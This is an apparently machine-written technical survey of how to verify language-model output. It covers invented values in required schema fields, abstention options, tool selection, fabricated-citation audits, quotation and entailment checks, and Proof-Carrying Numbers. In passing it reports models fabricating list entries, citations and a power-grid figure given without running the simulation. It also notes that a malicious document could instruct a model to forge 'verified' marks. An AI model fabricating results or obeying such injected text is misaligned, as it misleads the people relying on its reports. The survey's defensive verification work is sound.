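GPT-5.5 is the only model that clearly invented reactions because the schema had no value for abstaining. Eight of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the schema could add few more. Haiku's invention rate was zero because it refused in ways that broke the schema, and such refusals also explain most of Opus's low rate. Usman counts them as honest but notes that the receiving software would treat them as failures. A decoder that enforced the schema would have prevented these refusals.

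Usman repeated the test with support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required sentiment field, an enum, in all 20 trials, but it never invented a customer quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A required enum therefore needs an abstention value more urgently than a text field does. A warning in the prompt is a poor substitute, since Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and the instruction made no difference to four of them when the fields were required.

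### What an abstention value changes

Adding "insufficient_evidence" to the permitted values solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but did little for the open-weight models. Usman ran five open-weight models 40 times each with this value available and decoding enforced. None of them abstained on the sentiment, the themes of the replies or the representative reaction. They did abstain 12 times on the level of controversy, which shows that they could produce the value, but they had already invented a reaction elsewhere in the same object. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option when using it would mean giving up an answer, but this explanation assumes a degree of strategy that seems unlikely in models this small.

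Multiple-choice tests show the same weakness in larger models. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from ten-option maths questions and told the models to answer ABSTAIN if no option was valid. Nine models still picked a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Ignorance of the maths explains only some of these errors, because models still chose a wrong option 8.6% to 45.5% of the time on questions they had answered correctly in every earlier run.

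Kim and Jung also told the models that each answer would score 4 points for a correct option, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong option. If the penalty is *L* and the model thinks an option has probability *p* of being correct, choosing it raises the expected score only when 4*p* > *L*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *L*/(4 + *L*). Raising *L* from 0.5 to 2 triples that threshold, from 1/9 to 1/3, but it barely changed the models' choices. Changing the prompt's wording had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it could solve when the prompt stated only the penalty, and on 9.1% when the prompt also mentioned that there might be no valid option. Developers should therefore tell the model when to abstain, rather than only allowing it to abstain or warning of a penalty for guessing.

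A schema can create a less obvious version of the problem by requiring a minimum number of list entries. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open-weight models on documents that contained fewer true items than the minimum. When asked to list at least three requests from an email that contained only one, Qwen3.5-9B returned that request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and "Thanks, Alan".

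When the decoder enforced a minimum of three or five entries, 90.1% of the lists contained more entries than the document had true items. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this to 51.0%, and the two smallest models hardly used it. "N/A" worked much better when the minimum was one and the document had no true items. There it reduced the share of outputs with at least one false entry from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the 34.9% with no minimum.

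Asking a model to correct a rejected answer can make the answer worse. Many software libraries return the rejected answer to the model together with the validation error. Barali and Paudel did this with lists that fell short of the minimum. Qwen3.5-9B had given too many entries in 10.0% of its lists before the extra turn and did so in 69.0% afterwards. Kimi K3's share went up from 14.0% to 78.3%. The extra turn repeated a demand that the document could not meet, and the models often met it with false entries. In Bronder's experiment, an extra turn without new evidence left every unsupported claim in place.

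### Declining to call a tool

A model with external tools must sometimes decide that none of them fits. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) measured how constrained decoding affects this decision when "None" is always a permitted answer.

Lee paired each of 200 user requests with two lists of ten tools, only one of which included a suitable tool. For the other list, the correct answer was "None". Three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters answered in English and Korean under three conditions, with the same prompt in each. In the first, the models wrote freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, they wrote freely but stopped at the end of the first line. In the third, they wrote one line in which the decoder permitted only the ten tool names and "None".

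The table compares the restricted condition with free writing, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Language | No tool fits | A tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Accuracy fell clearly in four of the six cases where no tool fitted, and the changes in the other two could be chance. It rose in all six cases where a tool fitted. Averaged over both kinds of request, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, so a team that tracked only the overall score would favor the constraint without noticing that its model had become more likely to call a tool when none fitted.

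The middle condition shows that each total combines two effects. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the first line lowered accuracy on the "None" requests by 20.0 points and restricting the tokens raised it by 19.5, leaving almost no net change. For the 4-billion-parameter model, most of the large gain in choosing tools came from stopping at the first line.

Restricting the tokens turned 698 wrong answers on the "None" requests into correct ones. Before the restriction, 545 of these had contained no readable answer. The scoring rule had not rejected a correct "None" in any of the 698 cases, so the constraint was not simply exposing correct answers that were already there. Lee concludes that the constraint repairs unreadable output without improving judgment. That fits most of the repaired answers, but the other 153 had been readable and wrong.

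It is unclear why the models abstain less when "None" remains available. One likely cause is the effect behind the earlier "novobiocin" answers. It would favour tool names whenever a model was about to decline in words the list doesn't contain. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the harm to an answer was unrelated to the probability removed at the first token until about half had been removed, after which the harm rose steeply. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that a system should log how much probability the mask removes.

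The experiment used small models and a raw text-completion format that few deployed systems would use. Prompts for the "None" requests also included two worked examples answered "None", which probably helped the models abstain more accurately in all three conditions. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the accuracy levels.

### Abstaining too often

A model that always answered "None" would score 100% on half of Lee's requests and 0% on the other half. Any test of an abstention value must therefore include questions the evidence does settle. Usman did this with the support tickets. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every required field correctly in all 20 trials, which shows that the Claude models refused on the other tickets because the evidence was missing.

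Barali and Paudel found that encouraging abstention made the model miss more true items. When the schema showed a minimum of three or five items without enforcing it, 55.4% of lists had too many entries and the model missed 18.2% of the true items. Adding an instruction to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum cut the overlong lists to about 31% but raised the share of missed items to 24.3%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. For example, a missed allergy can kill a patient, while a falsely recorded one usually leads to a less suitable antibiotic.

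Bronder did not test whether models abstain needlessly, but trying every value of the missing cell would detect this. If every value gives "Lucas, established", a model that returns "not_established" has left out a claim that its evidence supports. The same computation can check both statuses.

A single abstention value can also hide the reason for abstaining. In Bronder's task, "not_established" is correct both when the model hasn't seen Emma's cell and when it has seen a YES there and knows that two candidates qualify. Another lookup would help only in the first case. A null in an allergy field is similarly ambiguous, since the record might never mention allergies, might state that the patient has none, or might contain two notes that disagree.

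*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, separates some of these cases by distinguishing a field with a value, a field that is explicitly null and a field missing from the output. It counts an invention when the model supplies a value but the correct entry is null, and an omission when the model leaves out a field that should have a value. A schema that requires every field removes the distinction between null and missing, because the model can omit information only by writing null. The hospital could restore it with separate values such as "not_mentioned", "recorded_as_none" and "notes_conflict", each of which is a claim about the record that someone can check.

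## Citations and quotations checked against their sources

Checking a status such as "notes_conflict" requires opening the notes, and a citation narrows down which ones to open. Once an answer names its source, a checker can test whether the source exists, whether the quoted words occur in it and whether the passage supports the claim. Each test is harder than the one before. A database lookup can usually confirm whether the source exists, and a string search can almost always confirm whether the quoted words occur in it, but a reader has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and that judgment can be wrong.

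### Whether the cited work exists

In the hospital example, checking that a cited note exists is trivial, because the record holds only notes 1 to 40. The check becomes difficult when a model may cite anything ever published. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) write in *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet*, that the references language models invent are often correctly formatted, credited to real researchers and plausibly dated.

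*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an audit of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. None of the 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for references contained a formal citation, so every fabricated citation followed a request for references. Similarly, models filled the required fields discussed earlier with something of the right form even when they had nothing to enter. A developer who requires a citation should therefore also permit "no source found".

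A program can look up a reference by identifier or by title. Most published papers have an identifier such as a DOI, and papers in the biomedical index PubMed also have a PubMed identifier. The program fetches the record for that identifier and compares it with the reference, because an invented title may appear with the identifier of an unrelated paper. If there is no identifier, the program searches an index for the title and accepts the closest match if the two titles are similar enough. The similarity threshold must be low enough to allow for typing errors and shortened titles, but high enough to exclude a different paper on the same subject.

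The *Lancet* audit used both methods. Topaz and colleagues took 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026, and kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier. Their software compared each reference with the record for its identifier. Pattern rules then discarded mismatches that came from garbled text, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, discarded those that looked like loose versions of a real title, such as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", short for a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. The team searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as an error if it turned up under a different identifier and as fabricated if it turned up in none of the four databases.

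They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the references checked. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to about one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The audit can't establish the cause. According to Practical Neurology, the letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, alongside careless use of AI. The rise began in mid-2024, roughly 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the letter attributes this delay to the 100 to 200 days papers take to get from submission to publication. That accounts for only about six of the 18 months. The rest may reflect slow adoption, or the later arrival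 of research tools that find and format references automatically.

### What a lookup misses and what it wrongly flags

Three reviewers checked 500 of the entries and estimated the audit's precision at 91%. If that rate holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 "fabricated" references are real works. The check could not measure recall.

The audit's recall is probably low. Topaz and colleagues excluded 28.5 million references that had no PubMed identifier, mostly websites, books and reports. But a paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier either, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it had been given another paper's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' matching software attached most of these identifiers and that the most blatant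 inventions are among the excluded references. The same reader reports at least nine apparently invented references in a single materials-science article, including one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and found a much larger number. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. Some references had always failed to match for ordinary reasons, so they counted only the excess over the unmatched share before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

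As a share of references, Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central is about 20 times what Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025. The two results conflict less than this gap suggests, because Topaz and colleagues probably missed most invented references, and the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured would include the effect of any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match. Zhao and colleagues' method can estimate how common invented references are, but it can't identify particular ones. Topaz and colleagues produced a list that an editor can act on.

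An unfiltered title search would give that editor too many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' first pass failed to match 4.9% of references, most often because the software had misread the title or the reference was to a source such as a news site. At arXiv's fabrication rate of 0.39%, that would mean more than ten false alarms for every invented reference. Cleaning the list with a language model cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further. Google Scholar also has gaps. Another Retraction Watch reader followed the links from the *Lancet* letter's own ten references and reported that two led to empty searches.

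A lookup can also accept an invented work. Zhao and colleagues count a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing something with the same title, so a fabricated reference that other authors have copied would pass.

Human review often misses non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. They mention reports of hallucinated material in court filings too, where a similar lookup against published decisions could catch an invented case.

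If no database is available, agreement between models is a fair substitute. *How LLMs Cite* reports that requiring at least three models to produce the same citation raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. This probably works because there are so many possible titles that models working independently rarely invent the same one. The filter presumably favours famous papers and discards obscure real ones. The text of a reference can also help identify fabrications. A classifier that saw only bibliographic text, tested on models left out of its training, rated a fabricated reference as more likely to be fake than a real one about 83% of the time. The main clue was that invented references list fewer authors.

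Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Many of these would pass a lookup because the cited work exists.

### Whether the quoted words are there

Requiring a quotation makes a citation more specific. GopherCite, a 2022 system from DeepMind, wrote each claim with a document title and a passage copied from that document, in a fixed syntax with markers between the parts. Constrained decoding kept the quotation verbatim by permitting only text that continued the passage in the document once the model had started to quote.

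A simpler approach lets the model write the quotation freely and then checks whether it exactly matches an unbroken stretch of the document. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) use this test. Their program converts typographic quotation marks and dashes to plain ones and collapses extra spaces before comparing the strings. It also requires quotations to have at least two words and eight characters, so a model can't pass the test with a single common word.

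The quotation must be contiguous because an ellipsis can join words that don't belong together. Suppose a note reads "She is allergic to latex. She tolerated penicillin well." The quotation "She is allergic to … penicillin" contains only words from the note, in the right order, and a program that tested each fragment separately would accept it.

In other systems, the model points to a location and software copies the text. With *Citations*, a feature of Anthropic's Claude API, the developer supplies the documents and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model answers in blocks of text, each of which can include pointers to one or more sentences, and the software converts each pointer into a location and the text found there. For the document "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", an answer about the sky includes the start position 20, the end position 36 and the text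 "The sky is blue." Positions count from zero, and the end position is the first character after the cited text. For PDFs, the location is a range of pages, so a person checking the citation has more to read.

Anthropic states that the citations feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply, so the cited passages exist. Misquotation is also unlikely because the software extracts the cited text. However, the feature does not guarantee that the cited sentence supports the claim, or that every claim has a citation.

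Built-in citations are hard to combine with JSON output. Anthropic advises against prompts that ask for JSON only, because the response may then contain few or no citations, and the documentation for its citations feature describes no way to enforce a JSON schema at the same time. To get a citation for each field, developers can ask for one line per field in ordinary text, such as "sky_color: blue", and build the structured data in their own code. They would then need to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. Cohere's JSON mode doesn't work with retrieved documents. The hospital would therefore have to write the schema check itself or do without built-in citations.

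### An exact quotation that misleads

Suppose note 17 reads:

"It is unlikely that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The rash appeared before the first dose."

Note 17 reads "It is unlikely that the patient is allergic to penicillin", but the assistant reports a penicillin allergy and cites the note, quoting only "the patient is allergic to penicillin". The cited note exists, and the quotation passes Pavlíček and colleagues' test because it is six words long, unbroken and exact. A judge that saw only the quotation would also accept the claim.

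Requiring a quotation to be contiguous prevents cuts in the middle but not at the ends. A system could extend every quotation to the full sentence before anyone judges it, which Anthropic's division into sentences does automatically. This would fix the problem with note 17. It would not help if the note read "The patient is allergic to penicillin, according to her mother. Testing in 2021 ruled this out," because the first sentence would still pass on its own. A hospital could instead use Anthropic's option for custom content, which leaves the developer's own blocks undivided, and supply each note as one block so that a citation always returns the whole note. But the assistant could still cite note 12 and ignore note 38, and every citation would take longer to read.

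Another remedy is to show the judge the text surrounding the quotation. Pavlíček and colleagues do this, but one of their cases shows that it doesn't always help. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The supplied passages had all been written for other claims, and one gave "A prank website called React 365" as the answer to a question about where "this statement" had appeared. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B quoted that answer as evidence against the vegan claim in two separate calls, and when it judged the quotation in another call, it agreed. The quotation was genuine, but "this statement" referred to a different statement, which the passage didn't identify.

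### Whether the passage supports the claim

Developers can judge support automatically with either an entailment model or a general language model acting as a judge. An entailment model is a classifier trained on human-labelled pairs of texts. It takes a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities: that the passage establishes the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. The developer accepts the claim if the first probability exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false acceptance rate and the recall. Strictly, entailment means that the claim must be true if the passage is, but the labels reflect what human readers would infer, which is a looser standard and varies between readers.

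A judge receives the same texts with written instructions, so a developer can tell it to check dates, quantities and who said what. It can also read several passages at once. It is slower, and its prior knowledge of the subject may influence a verdict that should rest on the passage alone.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured how often such judges err. They took 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated and gave each judge a packet of at least eight passages per claim. Some passages were the fact-checkers' notes on that claim, and the rest were notes on other claims. The judge had to answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". In the table, "not enough information" counts as declining to decide.

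| Judge | Right, of 300 | Decided, of 300 | Right when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |

Between 19% and 28% of the decided verdicts were therefore wrong, though these figures are not false acceptance rates. The judges were compressed models run on one machine with reasoning switched off, so stronger models would probably do better.

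The smallest judge got the most claims right because the others declined so often. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The relevant passage reported the crime and the sentence but not the names. The 9B judge called the missing names a minor gap and answered "supported", as the fact-checkers had. The 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information". This counted as an error, though a careful hospital would want the same answer if a note recorded an allergy without the patient's name. Some of the errors in the table are disagreements about how much a passage must establish, which are common with ordinary prose.

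A second test comes closer to measuring a false acceptance rate. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' notes on each claim and left only passages about other claims, so in most cases nothing in the packet could settle whether the claim was true. The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. If only "supported" counts as acceptance, the false acceptance rates were 3.7% and 2.3%. These rates are low, but the passages were fairly easy to reject. A passage that almost supports the claim, such as one about the right patient and a related drug, would be a harder test, and a model given the right record is most likely to cite that kind of passage.

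Zhang and colleagues' clinical test used a model to judge support. If that model erred about as often as these judges, the support figures in the first section are not accurate to the decimal places reported.

### Adding more judges

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two models, the proposers, offer evidence for or against the claim, each item with an exact quotation, and a program discards any quotation it can't find in the cited passage. Another model, the auditor, decides what each quotation establishes without being told which side it was meant to help. The program admits the evidence only if the auditor and the proposer agree. It then derives the verdict from the admitted evidence, and the Tribunal abstains if there is none.

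Across six combinations of models, the Tribunal reached a verdict on 149 to 168 of the 300 claims, and 77% to 81% of those verdicts were right, which is about as accurate as a single judge. With the 9B model in every role, it was right on 164 claims overall, against 186 for the same model as a single judge, because it abstained so often. Asking that judge five times with the passages in a different order and taking the majority verdict got 196 claims right. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one and the single judge's verdict otherwise got 195 right. The Tribunal's main advantage is that it leaves a list of quotations that people can inspect, though a right verdict doesn't show that the quotations justify it.

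Some of its abstentions came from rules that were too strict. One claim was that tourism made up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the packet gave three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three single judges refuted the claim. The auditor in the all-27B Tribunal agreed, but the program blocked the evidence because a rule required the claim to specify a period and it didn't. All six Tribunals abstained. If the number had been tied to a database entry, the entry could have supplied the period.

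A second judge from a different developer is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. To measure how far two judges make the same errors, Pavlíček and colleagues compare the share of claims on which both are right or both wrong, *c*obs, with the share expected from their accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ if their errors were independent:

*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

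A κ of 0 means the errors coincide no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they fall on exactly the same claims. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were each right on just over half the claims, so *c*exp is about 0.50. Their κ was 0.78, so they were right or wrong together on about 89% of claims. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 115 times out of 124. Much of this was probably a shared tendency to leave claims undecided. Still, agreement is much weaker evidence here than it was for references, because two models that err independently can easily give the same wrong verdict when there are only four possible verdicts.

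### Citations found after the answer

None of these checks depends on whether the model found its source before or after it answered. A claim is supported if the note establishes it, even if the model answered without consulting the notes and then searched for one that matched.

A false acceptance rate that seems low for a single note can be far too high when software searches the whole record. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts an irrelevant note 2% of the time, and the software tries the record's 40 notes one by one until the judge accepts one. If the errors are independent, a baseless claim gets an approved citation with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The remedy is to measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the search, on claims that the record doesn't support.

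A citation found afterwards also doesn't show why the model gave its answer. One way to find out is to remove the evidence and ask again. Pavlíček and colleagues did this in their second test, although they designed it to study abstention. Without the relevant notes, the 9B judge repeated its earlier verdict on 33 claims, about one in six of those it had decided with the notes. The 27B judge did so on 17, or about one in nine. Either the models remembered the answers, which is plausible for published fact-checks, or the unrelated passages happened to help. The all-9B Tribunal reached 38 verdicts without the relevant notes, each with a quotation that had passed both the exact-match check and the auditor. Of these verdicts, 28 matched the fact-checkers'.

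Developers can put the quotation field before the answer field so that the model must write its evidence first, which is worth doing for the same reason that a reasoning field belongs before the answer. But the order of the fields doesn't show whether the model selected the quotation before the answer. A model that is already likely to answer "penicillin" can select a quotation that supports that answer.

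### What readers do with the results

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that finds sources for an answer after it is complete, and tested it on readers. One language model answers a question about a set of papers. Another model splits the answer into claims and matches them with claims already extracted from the papers. The interface shows readers which claims in the answer have a match and which relevant claims from the papers are missing from the answer.

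The system also flags evidence in the answer that seems to have no basis in the papers, using similarity, a cruder measure than entailment. It turns each piece of text into a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It flags evidence that scores below 0.55. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose this permissive threshold after trying five examples, partly to avoid swamping readers with warnings. Text reporting a penicillin allergy and text ruling one out would probably score well above 0.55 because they share a subject.

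Splitting text into claims can also introduce errors. The extraction method found 62% of the listed claims in one test collection and 88% in another. A claim that the software doesn't extract never gets checked, and the reader may take the missing flag to mean that the claim is supported.

In the test, 26 NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked sentences in the model's answers to source text. Average trust in the model was 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the plain links, a statistically significant difference. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance on the model by dividing the number of word edits by the length of the longer version and subtracting the result from 1, so an untouched draft scores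 1. Reliance hardly differed, at 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the plain links.

Participants had little time to do otherwise. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, a new answer took about 90 seconds to appear, and participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Clinicians work under similar time pressure, so systems that flag unverified claims but still pass them to staff may have the same problem.

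The reliance measure would give the same score to a participant who checked every sentence and found nothing to change as to one who checked nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count how many unsupported claims the participants caught, the figure a hospital would most need before relying on flags.

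## Numbers bound to entries in a database

A model that judges whether a passage supports a claim can misread the passage. Checking a number copied from a database requires less interpretation, because a program can fetch the stored value and compare the two. Solatorio, of the World Bank, based Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN) on this comparison. The name alludes to proof-carrying code, but the "proof" attached to each number is only a pointer to a database entry.

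### From database entry to tagged number

When a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024, the system first queries a statistical database. It passes each result to the model as a record containing an identifier, the indicator, the entity, the time, the value, the unit, and metadata such as the dataset's version. In Solatorio's main example, the record "clm_7ef6" gives the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024 as 5.7%. Solatorio calls the record a claim, but "entry" is clearer because the sentence the model then writes is also a claim.

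The model must put every number it takes from an entry inside a tag with the entry's identifier, such as `<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>`. A program then looks up the identifier and compares the tagged number *x* with the stored value *v*. The developer or data provider chooses a policy that permits one or more of four matching rules.

| Rule | Accepts *x* if | Example for a stored value |
|---|---|---|
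| Exact | *x* = *v* | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounded | *x* and *v* are equal after rounding both to *d* decimals | 6 for 5.7, with *d* = 0 |
| Alias | *x* times a permitted multiplier equals *v* | 12 for 12,000, with "K" for thousand |
| Tolerance | *x* is within a set margin of *v* and the tag includes a word such as "about" | "about 5.5" for 5.7, with a margin of 5% |

Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and rounding to one decimal for economic growth.

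The software displays each number in one of three states. A verified number has passed the check and gets a badge with details of its source. A flagged number has a tag but failed the check, so it gets a warning. A bare number has no tag and appears without a mark.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69. The policy required an exact match, so the software flagged the number. The model would have had to copy all fifteen digits to get the badge.

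### Why the display software does the checking

A model can write "verified" or a tick as easily as any other text, and a malicious document in its context could contain instructions to do so. PCN therefore has the software that displays the answer add the mark. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* gives the related reason that prompting a model to use only the supplied data doesn't ensure that it will. Developers can also change models without rewriting the check.

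Solatorio proves that no symbol in the model's text can change the status the program assigns to a number. However, the theorem doesn't cover everything the reader sees on the screen. The sample code removes old marks only inside tags, so a tick the model generated after an untagged number would probably stay visible. Developers could prevent this by stripping such symbols or designing a badge that plain text can't imitate.

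### What the theorems promise

The soundness theorem states that if the program marks a number as verified, some entry matches it under the policy. The fail-closed theorem states that a number stays unverified if it has no valid identifier, points to an entry that doesn't exist, or fails the comparison. Solatorio proves each theorem in a sentence or two, because the program is designed to mark a number as verified only after a successful comparison.

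The main strength of the theorems is that they hold for any model. They still require trusting the matching program, the policy, the database and the code that retrieves the entries. They also guarantee only that a number with the badge matches its entry. If a user asks about 2024 and the model retrieves and tags the figure for 2023, the number still gets the badge.

The third result, monotonicity, is the one mentioned earlier about stricter policies. The reasoning is that a number needs to pass only one of the permitted rules to be marked, so removing a rule can't add any marks. Solatorio concludes that relaxing a policy never removes a number's mark. This is true when a developer adds a rule, but it can be false when they relax the rounding rule by reducing the number of decimals.

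### Two tests of the rounding rule

If the stored value is 5.54 and the model writes 5.46, the program accepts the number when rounding to one decimal, because both become 5.5, but rejects it when rounding to zero decimals, because they become 6 and 5. The lemma is true by definition if "stricter" means "accepts a subset of the same numbers", but rounding to more decimals is not always stricter in that sense.

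The rule also accepts numbers that are not correctly rounded. At zero decimals, a stored 5.7 and a displayed 6.4 both round to 6, so the 6.4 gets the badge, as would any displayed number from 5.5 up to but not including 6.5. The error can approach a whole unit, while correct rounding to a whole number is never off by more than half a unit.

A better rule would round only the stored value, to the number of decimals the reader sees. If the displayed number *x* has *k* decimals and the policy requires at least *d*, the program should accept *x* only when

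*x* = round*ₖ*(*v*) and *k* ≥ *d*

With *v* = 5.7 and *d* = 0, this rule accepts 6 and 5.7. It rejects 6.4, because 5.7 rounded to one decimal is 5.7. It also rejects 6.0, which suggests a precision the number doesn't have. The program has to count the decimals in the text, since many programming languages treat 6 and 6.0 as equal. Raising *d* now only removes numbers from the accepted set, so developers can safely use it as a setting for strictness.

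Under the stricter rule, 6 may or may not be an acceptable report of 5.7. Solatorio's introduction gives a model's report of 6% growth as an example of a hallucinated number, but in a later example 6 passes verification under whole-number rounding. The meaning of the badge therefore depends on the policy, and readers need to know which policy applies.

The alias rule has a similar gap. As printed, it requires only that some permitted multiplier make the numbers equal. If the stored value is 12,000 and the tag contains 12, the number passes whether the next word is "thousand" or "million". Solatorio's sample prompt also puts the currency outside the tag, so the program wouldn't detect a wrong currency.

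### Numbers the model does not tag

PCN's usefulness depends on how often models tag their numbers. Solatorio mentions early experiments with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures.

A model may also skip the database or tool. *Grid-Mind* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, used in a system for assessing new connections to a power grid, gave the capacity at one connection point as "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. PCN would show the 127 as a bare number, and a reader would have to notice the missing badge, which is hard because ordinary text contains many harmless bare numbers, such as years and page references.

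Numbers are also bare when a model calculates them, for example by subtracting one year's growth from the next, because no entry contains the result. Solatorio leaves such cases to future work. *VeriFin* (2026) addresses them for company accounts by accepting a number only if filed facts and an independently established calculation support it.

A separate program can find numbers that the writing model leaves untagged. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), a tagger reads each finished memo, extracts its claims and sends each one to a suitable check, such as a lookup for a revenue figure or a recalculation for a growth rate. The tagger extracted 77,272 claims from memos by four agents. It can also miss claims, but a developer can measure its recall once for a given kind of document instead of relying on each new model to follow the tagging instructions.

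### Letting software write the number

An earlier system, SymGen, avoids copying errors by having software fill in the values. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave models data in JSON and told them to write field names where values should go. For a basketball report, the model writes a reference to the field `visitor.city`, which the software replaces with "Portland". Readers can hover over the word to see which field it came from. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of two quarters' scores, for the software to carry out.

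Three of the researchers checked 20 basketball reports from each of two models and judged more than 99% of the references correct in context. The researchers also tried searching finished text for each stored value and linking every match to its field. This found the right field for only 35% to 46% of references, because a game's data has about 640 fields and many contain the same number. Finding a number in the source is therefore poor evidence that it means what the sentence implies.

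SymGen doesn't stop the model from typing values itself. In one sample biography, GPT-4 used references for most facts but typed the year of an award, 1911, directly. A decoder could block digits outside references, but it would still allow numbers written as words, such as "five children" in the same biography.

Sixty people took part in a test of whether the references help readers. Each judged four basketball reports, two with the hover labels and two without. The researchers put an error in about half of the reports by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most 2. With the labels, participants took 1.98 minutes per report instead of 2.50 and were slightly more confident in their answers, but they were no better at detecting errors. This is discouraging because the labels named the wrong field whenever there was an error. In a practice example, the text credited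 Stephen Curry with 38 points, while the label showed that 38 was his team's three-point percentage. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (MIT News, 2024) says that a model could cite the wrong variable and the person checking it might not notice.

Copying a value has an advantage over referring to it when the model points to the wrong entry. Suppose growth is 5.7%, but the model points to the inflation entry, which contains 3.2. PCN flags the copied 5.7 because it doesn't match the entry, while SymGen prints 3.2 as the growth rate, with a working link to its source. However, SymGen can't misquote a value it refers to, and its software could round 5.69201612823412 without raising a false alarm. A system could combine the two designs by having the model write both a reference and a value, and displaying the stored value only if the two values match. If growth and inflation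 were equal, none of these designs would detect the wrong pointer.

### A correct number in a false sentence

PCN compares only values, so it can verify a number that the sentence misdescribes. Suppose the model points to the entry for GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 and tags the 5.7 correctly, but writes "Inflation in the Philippines was 5.7% in 2024". PCN would verify the number. It would also do so if the sentence named Thailand or the year 2019. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be 5.69%", although the returned entry does not identify the figure as a projection. With rounding to two decimals, PCN would have marked that number as verified.

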